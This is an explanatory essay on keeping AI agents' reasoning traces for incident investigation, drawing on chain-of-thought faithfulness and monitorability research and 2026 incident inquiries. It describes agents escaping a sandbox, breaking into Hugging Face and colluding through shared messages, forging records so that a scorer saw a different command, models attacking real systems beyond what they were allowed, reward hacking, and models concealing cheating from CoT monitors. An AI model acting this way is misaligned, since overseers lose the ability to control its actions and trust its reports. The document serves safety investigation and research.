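# Whether AI agent records should keep the agent's reasoning

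## What a reasoning trace is and where it sits in an agent's record

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database, so it can take many steps towards a goal by itself. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the trace, the model may restate the task, compare approaches, identify an error and choose its next step.

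*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can cause the same harm. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In harmful misoperation, there is no attacker, and the agent turns a vague request into an irreversible action the user never intended, such as deleting the wrong files. The two can look identical from outside, so the reasoning trace, if it was kept, is the obvious place to look when investigating which one occurred.

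*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that public collections of AI incidents usually lack reasoning traces, because reporting is voluntary and the text can be sensitive. It recommends what the developer and the deployer should retain for investigators. The developer trains the model and normally serves it, while the deployer puts the agent to work and is responsible for what it does. The auditability principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says agent developers should build logs that capture reasoning traces, inputs, tool calls and outcomes, including the plans an agent rejected. The objections to keeping traces are doubts about whether the text reflects what the model computed, the cost of storing it, and developers' claim that they are entitled to withhold it.

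### How a model comes to write before it acts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through text the model writes and then reads back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, infer that on tasks with enough serial steps a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. They add that people can read this text by default, because models first learn from human language and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way. Neither point guarantees that the model writes down all the relevant reasoning. On easier tasks the model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and a reader can rely on the text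 less.

Researchers first obtained such text by asking for it in the prompt. Reasoning models learn to produce it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. In the basic form of this training, the reward depends only on the result, so the trace comes under less pressure to look helpful and harmless than the answer does. The trace interests investigators largely because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intent to misbehave.

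The agent loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set A of things it can do in its environment. *ReAct* enlarged that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language and each element of L is a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation, but it joins the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought) and later choices can draw on it. On a fact-checking test, the same model scored 60.9 per cent with thoughts and 58.9 per cent without them. The difference was clearer in a household text game, where an agent without thoughts did not recognise that a basin held no pepper shaker and kept trying actions that could not work.

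By that definition, a thought leaves no record outside the agent, so it survives only if somebody stores it. A tool call usually does leave one, such as an entry in a database's log or a copy of a message on a mail server.

Current products follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model writes its reasoning and a call to a weather tool, the deployer's software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues from where it stopped. A longer task repeats this cycle many times, often with new reasoning after each result. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

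### What can end up in the record

The simplest record is the action log, which lists the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results, but not its reasoning. A deployer can normally compile one because the deployer's own software runs most of the tools, but even this record can lack detail. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, builds a timeline of each turn from model calls, tool runs and approval requests, but the settings determine whether it includes their contents. Among the frameworks Cloudflare supports, Think stores no messages, tool arguments or results by default, while Flue stores all of them. Without the contents, a log may show that the agent used the database tool at a certain moment, but not the command.

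The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model produced it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machines can get it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not return the raw trace to customers, but customers can get a reasoning summary, a shorter text that another model usually writes. Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summary, and the reasoning model never receives the summary.

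Customers also receive encrypted reasoning, the raw trace in a form that only the developer can read. After a tool result comes back, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so the deployer's software returns the encrypted blocks unchanged and the developer's server decrypts them. The deployer's machines handle the complete reasoning throughout the run, but the deployer cannot read it. OpenAI counts its limits on reusing these blocks among its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on text that another produced.

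*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks such material by its distance from the model's computation. Internal activations come first, then the raw trace, then summaries and other processed versions, and last the explanation in a user interface. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary, for example, may leave out hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. These kinds of material can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a deployer asks Anthropic for summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and nothing marks which is which.

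### An invented case: the deleted table

Suppose a retailer gives an agent access to its database and file store and tells it to "clean up last week's temporary data". The agent runs for 60 steps and writes 40,000 reasoning tokens, very roughly 30,000 words. At step 58 it deletes a production table that holds live customer orders, then reports that the cleanup is complete.

The retailer has a full action log with all contents. Three things in it stand out. At step 12 the agent opened a notes file in which somebody outside the company had planted a line telling maintenance agents to delete that very table. At step 31 it listed a backup that contained a table of the same name. And after every deletion the tool returned a figure for disk space freed, which the retailer uses to score cleanup runs. At least four explanations fit:

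- The agent misread the instruction, and took "last week's temporary data" to cover any table with last week's rows in it.
- It obeyed the text in the notes file.
- It understood the instruction and ignored the notes file, but wrongly believed that the table was a copy, because it had seen the same name in the backup.
- It was pursuing the score, and deleted the largest table it could find because that raised the figure. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in the measure that it was trained or set to maximise.

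All four causes produce the same commands in the same order, but they need different repairs. The repair for the planted line is better screening of files. For a misreading, it is clearer instructions or a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes anything. A mistaken belief about the backup suggests that the agent needs a better view of which tables are live. If the agent was chasing the score, the retailer should change the score, and the developer may have a training problem that affects every other customer. Ezell and colleagues sort causes similarly, into flaws in the system's design and training, conditions in its surroundings, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. They do so partly because different parties can act on each.

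| Record | What it could separate in the deleted-table case |
|---|---|
| Action log without contents | Nothing. It would not even show the planted line or the backup listing. |
| Action log with contents | None of the four here. Had no file contained a planted instruction, it would have ruled that explanation out. |
| Reasoning summary | Possibly the planted text or the score, if the summary mentions them. Misreading and mistaken belief easily merge into a phrase such as "removed temporary tables". |
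| Encrypted reasoning | Nothing for the retailer. For the developer, whatever the raw trace could separate. |
| Raw trace | All four, if the model wrote its reason down and the text reflects what drove the deletion. |

The last row is plausible. Korbak and colleagues report that models which follow planted instructions or exploit a flawed reward often write this in their traces, and one of their examples reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A raw trace can also help rule out an explanation. If the agent read the notes file at step 12, wrote that the line looked suspicious and moved on, the planted-text explanation becomes much less likely. A summary of 60 steps might well omit that sentence, and the action log could not contain it.

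### Faithfulness and monitorability

The last row of the table requires the text to reflect what drove the deletion. This is a matter of faithfulness, which is the degree to which a reasoning trace states the factors that produced the answer or action. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses the term in much the same way. Li and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires the model's activations to encode the content of a reasoning step and that encoding to help cause the output. Traces do not always meet either standard, and they sometimes omit factors that influenced the output.

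Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The monitor can be a person but is more usually another model that flags misconduct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explicitly distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness and focuses on whether a dangerous action that required reasoning leaves incriminating text that a monitor can read.

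A trace that gives the agent's true reasons is neither necessary nor sufficient for a monitor to catch a mistake. A monitor that looks for deletions of live tables could catch step 58 from the command alone, even if the reasoning around it were misleading. A trace might also give the agent's true reason for thinking the table was a copy, and a monitor without information about the retailer's backups might accept that reason.

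An investigator who wants to know why the table was deleted needs a faithful trace, and a monitor's success or failure is poor evidence of whether a trace is faithful. Two studies by Li and colleagues illustrate this. In one, they told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and GPT-5.4, acting as monitor, correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the model had switched to that answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, and the researchers could not establish that the traces were faithful. In the other, a jury of three models judged analyses of security flaws, using the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It gave the right label for the main model 42 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 53 per cent. Yet there was some evidence, though not full validation, that the model's internal representation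 of the reasoning affected its answers. The samples are small, and the researchers expect newer models to make better monitors.

### Reading a trace live and keeping it

Most of the research on monitoring concerns reading the trace while the agent works. An automated monitor reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, and the system can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person for review. In the retailer's case, this could have saved the table. This kind of monitoring needs only brief access to the text, so the trace doesn't have to be stored.

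An investigator arrives later, knowing that something went wrong, and wants to find out why. The investigator can ask questions that nobody thought of while the agent was running, such as whether the same notes file influenced other runs. A live monitor can tolerate false alarms where the model can easily try again, but an investigator who picks the wrong explanation repairs the wrong thing and may blame the wrong party. Cloudflare keeps its traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid one, so a retailer that noticed the missing orders after two weeks would find no traces left to investigate. Monitoring is separate from storage, so a developer could monitor every raw trace live and store none of them, or a deployer could store encrypted reasoning for years without reading it.

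Whether the 40,000 tokens belong in the retailer's record thus depends on several things. One is how confident anyone can be that the sentence "this table is a copy", if it appears in the trace, explains why the agent deleted the table. Another is who holds the trace, since the retailer answers for the deletion and the developer may have the only readable text. Keeping the trace also takes storage and could expose customer data, because an agent that reads customer orders may repeat them in its reasoning. Finally, somebody has to decide who may read it, whether that is the retailer, the customers whose orders vanished, an outside investigator or a court, and whether the developer can refuse them.

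## What kept reasoning has shown investigators after incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The inquiry had two parts, which correspond fairly well to the action log and the reasoning trace. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were checking its account of what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, were using raw traces to assess the models' behaviour.

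### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task gives the agent a software flaw to use to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access. They got out, and Hugging Face later used its logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions they took over four and a half days. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) drew up a chronology from an OpenAI conference talk. By that account, OpenAI found out that its agents were the intruders when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

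The agents had gone after private datasets, which suggested that they wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported this on 29 July. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's technical account added that the agent had mostly been working out what it could do, and had been fairly cautious.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not yield the flag. The agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 eventually did. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They did not submit it because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer, the system that grades each run, would check their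 transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without solving the task. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way round it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. An investigator who had only the agents' commands would have struggled to guess this motive, because it depended on a false belief.

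### How METR read the traces

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. Each transcript recorded the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators and OpenAI traced a sample of messages back to their senders and found that this set covered only about 30 per cent of the activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that the final set contains a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

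Nobody read all of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators read messages and some passages themselves, but the analysis agents had usually picked the passages.

The finding about motive rests on a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An analysis agent tagged each transcript with every motive it detected. It tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or records of other runs. When it had to choose one primary motive, it chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. It also thinks the two motives are often hard to separate,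 because an agent could want the record of another run for reasons other than copying the solution.

The direction of this finding is more reliable than the percentages. The agents already had a general way to produce flags, so they had little to gain from an answer key, and their messages to one another support the same conclusion as their reasoning. But evidence from agents that joined at the peak can't show what the first ones wanted, and some of the leaders had only a vague hope. One that became a chief coordinator reasoned that other agents' logs might at least contain something new.

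### What only the reasoning could show

The traces were most useful for showing what agents had considered but not done. An action log can show that no agent raised the alarm, but not whether any agent thought of doing so. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone. One agent stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, but an action log would show only that it was doing something else.

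Agents also wrote that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another noted the same problem and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The traces are strong evidence that these agents, at least, did not misunderstand the task. METR looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so it can't say how common it was.

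The reasoning also helped investigators where the log was false. Agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make the record show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain such substitutions. In one, the output doesn't match the command, and the agent notes excitedly in its next lines of reasoning that the trick has worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, so the agents had never learned to worry about a scorer reading them. The substitutions METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

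In the cases of record tampering METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, even though tampering looks like an attempt to hide from the people in charge. Evidence that agents were hiding from humans was rare and mostly weak. The clearest examples came from the attack itself, where agents gave malicious code bland, dishonest descriptions.

One of these examples also shows how much METR relied on its AI readers. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under an innocuous label. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the episode for METR, suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever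 agent it was reading about. METR worries that the resulting picture is too charitable, and it couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it.

Even so, one of the investigators wrote in a thread reposted by The Code that they had reached a pretty good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned on some important topics, but that investigator expects this kind of work to get harder.

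### Anthropic's withdrawn explanation

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

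The reasoning made the attacks look like a mistake. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had said it believed.

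Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result, on its own, from an incident in which the model had published a package, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real following an action only 1 per cent of the time. The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after it committed to publishing the package, but almost never by the time it published it.

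The investigators also edited the transcripts, resumed the runs from the edited point and counted what the models did next. The results differed across the three incidents.

| Model | Its stated reason | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was a simulation | Added signs that the system was real, just before it committed to publishing the package | It said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11. It went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. |
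| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants | Inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real | It backed off within ten turns in every replay, against 5.5 per cent with no edit and 14 per cent with a neutral sentence. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Added a record showing an established business, or a notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 67 per cent of replays with the business record, 23 per cent with the notice and 69 per cent with neither. |

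Stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 said but left its behaviour roughly the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it attacked because it thought nothing was real. The belief did have some influence, however. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated one. Opus 4.7's stated reason is better supported, because its behaviour depended a good deal on whether it had permission and barely on whether the company was real. The internal model's result shows that such a sentence can control what the model does, but does not prove that the sentence it originally wrote did so.

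Whether Mythos 5 was being dishonest remains unclear. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also used a tool that turns the model's internal activations into written descriptions. In 19 per cent of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the description included a sign that they were real. These descriptions can include false details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Despite its regrets about July, Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them.

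The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the incident. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only around 1 per cent when it could, because the references to a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. In the internal model's case the reasoning helped, since the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning had not pointed out the harm.

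In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an action was more telling than the reasoning. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It issued a command to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended, and between attempts it broke into an outside system. Anthropic worries less about this case than the others, largely because of these attempts to quit. An action log with no reasoning in it would still have captured the command.

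The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, had an incident while testing Mythos 5. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in a routine evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters off. To find out why, Anthropic plans a separate assessment of the transcripts, and it has built a simulation that combines features of this incident and its own. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In every harmful run, it reasoned as if its surroundings were fake in some way, or at least as if the people it met were bots. The model was right that it was in a simulation, so these runs can't show whether it would have stopped for real people.

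### What a stated reason changes

Developers can make some repairs without knowing why an agent acted as it did. Both developers have tightened the isolation of their test environments, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. An action log is enough to show that an agent got out and roughly where.

Closing only the agents' way out can leave the cause in place, though. On 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from agents crashed the software store they were misusing. OpenAI paused several evaluations, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and METR recounts that agents were leaving one another messages again within a day. METR's account points to the impossible tasks as the reason agents went looking for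 a way out, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. This suggests removing such tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

Anthropic has tested the second option. It changed the internal model's instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid justification. When Anthropic replayed the task from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. The earlier Opus 4.6 checkpoint's failed attempts to quit suggest the same fix.

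The plan in OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes stronger network protections, monitoring of reasoning traces, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developer intends) as of security.

An agent's stated reason can also affect who is blamed for an incident, although none of these investigations decides legal liability and the tests had no ordinary customer or separate deployer. As long as Anthropic accepted that its models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, most of the blame fell on the configuration error in an exercise that an outside partner had built. When Anthropic came to doubt that explanation, it examined its own training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without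 certain exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Responsibility also depends on how the task was worded. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope, so whoever set the exercises bears some responsibility for Opus 4.7's assumption that a reachable company with the right name was an allowed target. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and their reasoning shows that they understood the limit. For the retailer with the deleted table, the question would be whether it gave a vague instruction or bought an agent that ignored a clear one. If the agent had instead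 followed the planted line in the notes file, investigators would look at who let outsiders write to that file and how well the developer had trained the model to resist such text.

Third, investigators can use kept reasoning to find similar cases. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that matched and found no further incident of similar or greater severity. That search was based on what agents had done, but Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the excuse the model had given, looking for reckless or dishonest acts that it had justified by calling its surroundings simulated. These acts appeared in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic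 has since fixed or removed many of these tasks. A search for real damage would have missed the acts, because the training surroundings really were simulated and no outsider came to harm.

OpenAI's case shows the harm in searching late. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. When OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, it erased the messages agents had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

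### Who could supply the traces

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its own machines, but it had none of the agents' reasoning, all of which came from OpenAI. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

OpenAI also fixed the dates and agreed the seven questions that the investigation would answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, although nearly everything it reviewed came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the published one, so METR paraphrased others. METR took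 no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and it stands by its conclusions. It admits, however, that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has when it investigates US transport accidents, and for the law to require this if necessary.

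The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted a full investigation to include both. Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, which covers transcripts from outside the dates of Anthropic's incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation.

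METR also could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. So METR could read what the agents had written, but it could not question them or replay their decisions with the evidence changed, as Anthropic did before it withdrew its first explanation.

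## Why the written reasoning can differ from the computation

Investigators who can't rerun a model, as METR could not, have few ways to check its written reasoning, so it matters how closely that reasoning reflects the computation behind the agent's actions. It reflects some of that computation closely and some hardly at all, depending largely on how hard the task is and how the developer built and trained the model.

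### From one token to the next

Suppose a model has L layers. To produce a token, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at the first layer, uses them to compute another list at the second, and carries on up to layer L, where it picks the token. The activations stay inside the machine. Only the token reaches the trace, and it can't hold much. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A list of 8,000 activations at 16 bits each comes to 128,000 bits, and every layer has such a list. (These sizes are only for illustration.)

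In one pass, a model can perform at most L steps that each depend on the one before. If it writes n tokens and reads them back, it can perform up to n × L such steps. Korbak and colleagues' point about working memory rests on this arithmetic.

The model can also do work that it doesn't write about. While it computes a new token, each layer can look up what the layer below computed for every earlier token. While writing a bland phrase like "Next, let me check", the model can therefore make progress on the agent's decision and use that progress when it computes later tokens, even if the trace never mentions it. The model can do a lot of computation this way, but no chain of steps can be longer than the number of layers unless it goes through the written text.

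Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime. If it can't answer in a single pass, it has to try divisors, and if it writes "not 2, not 3, not 5, but 7 × 13 = 91", the answer comes from that text. But 91 may have appeared so often in another model's training data that the model can answer no in a single pass. It can still write the same line, because people usually explain the answer that way, and the line then justifies an answer the model had already reached. A third model might find the divisor 7 without writing out the search and use the text only for the multiplication. A reader would see the same correct arithmetic in all three cases.

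In the retailer's case, the agent would need very little reasoning to judge that a table is a copy because its name also appears in a backup. It could do that in one pass and then write any reason, or none. Organising 60 steps of cleanup takes far more reasoning, so much of the plan probably has to appear in the trace. An investigator can therefore expect a better record of how the agent went about its work than of the one judgement that went wrong. The Hugging Face agents' theory about the scorer was easier to recover because they could hardly have planned around it for days without writing it down.

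### What the hint experiments measured

Researchers were testing the link between written reasoning and answers before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often on the new questions and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning off partway or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, and larger models tended to depend less on the written reasoning.

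Anthropic applied the hint idea to two reasoning models in April 2025. Its researchers added hints to test questions and looked for cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. If the model gave some other answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a complete trace ought to mention it. The score is a simple fraction:

mention rate = (switches where the trace mentions the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

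Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press account of this research, reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

Scores of this kind contain some noise. Models answer the same question differently from run to run, so a few of the switches would have happened without the hint, and omitting a hint that had no effect is not a flaw in the trace. OpenAI uses a filter to reduce this noise in similar tests, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with that model in September. But chance switches could hardly explain a gap as large as the one Anthropic found.

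Anthropic also rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of recording that they had followed the hints. A false argument is worse for an investigator than an omission because it can lead them to fix the wrong problem. For example, an agent that deleted the retailer's table to raise its score might argue that the table was obsolete. An investigator who believed this would rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the scoring unchanged.

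### What an unmentioned hint proves

Later in 2025, METR argued that such results make traces look less useful than they are, because the hints were so easy to use. A model can use a hint in one pass, without writing about it, if the hint gives the answer. When METR tested hints that took several steps to work out, the models nearly always wrote those steps in the trace. By this argument, a trace can be very informative about anything complicated the model did, even if it is a poor account of everything that influenced the model.

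Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava question whether the mention test measures faithfulness. In a paper at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in July 2026, they showed that a hint can shape the steps a model writes without the model naming the hint. For example, if the hint points to option C, the model may look for considerations in favour of C, write them down and reason from them to C. The written steps led to the answer even though they leave out the hint. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness.

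People want different things from a trace, and I would not expect more data alone to settle this dispute.

 

The mention test checks whether the trace lists what influenced the answer. The stricter definition that Li and colleagues use requires that the written steps helped to produce the answer. A trace can pass either test and fail the other, and which one matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the retailer suspects that the agent misread its instruction, it needs the steps that led to the deletion and can tolerate a missing influence or two. If it suspects the planted line in the notes file, it needs the mention test, with the planted line as the hint. A trace could contain a careful argument that the table is out of date and do well on the other measures, yet leave out the cause the retailer is looking for by never mentioning the file. Anthropic's percentages are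 a reason for caution about such omissions, but they are averages over test questions and don't give the odds that any particular trace is complete.

Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, argue that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish faithfulness at all. They would rather measure whether a reader can pick out the property of interest, and they use three kinds of test:

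- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and a monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

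Guan and colleagues score monitors by g-mean², which multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor catches) by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On these tests, monitors did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

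This is a good argument about monitors, but it applies less well to an investigator who wants to know what caused the agent's behavior. Of the three tests, intervention is closest to the investigator's task, because the monitor has to work out from the record whether a particular influence affected that behavior.

### How training weakens the connection

If developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace, the trace can become a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a model that cheated on coding tasks. They penalised the model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it, so the monitor lost its best evidence.

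OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. It repeated the commitment earlier in 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The paper studies what OpenAI calls controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. OpenAI wants controllability to be low because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when a user asks probably can't disguise that reasoning for its own purposes either.

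The results were reassuring at the time. Across 13 models, between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of traces complied with the instruction. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Reinforcement learning also seemed to help, since one open-weight model's compliance score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

In GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that nobody had put significant direct pressure on the traces, and is still investigating the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study from November, found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. A promise not to grade the reasoning is therefore worth having, but it doesn't guarantee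 that the reasoning will stay as hard to control as it was.

Cost pushes developers towards shorter traces. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short trace. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, which means higher bills and slower answers for a company that handles millions of requests. Training can also shorten traces. Guan and colleagues followed two OpenAI training runs and found little loss of monitorability on average. On some tasks where the model could get by with less reasoning, however, its traces became shorter and harder to monitor.

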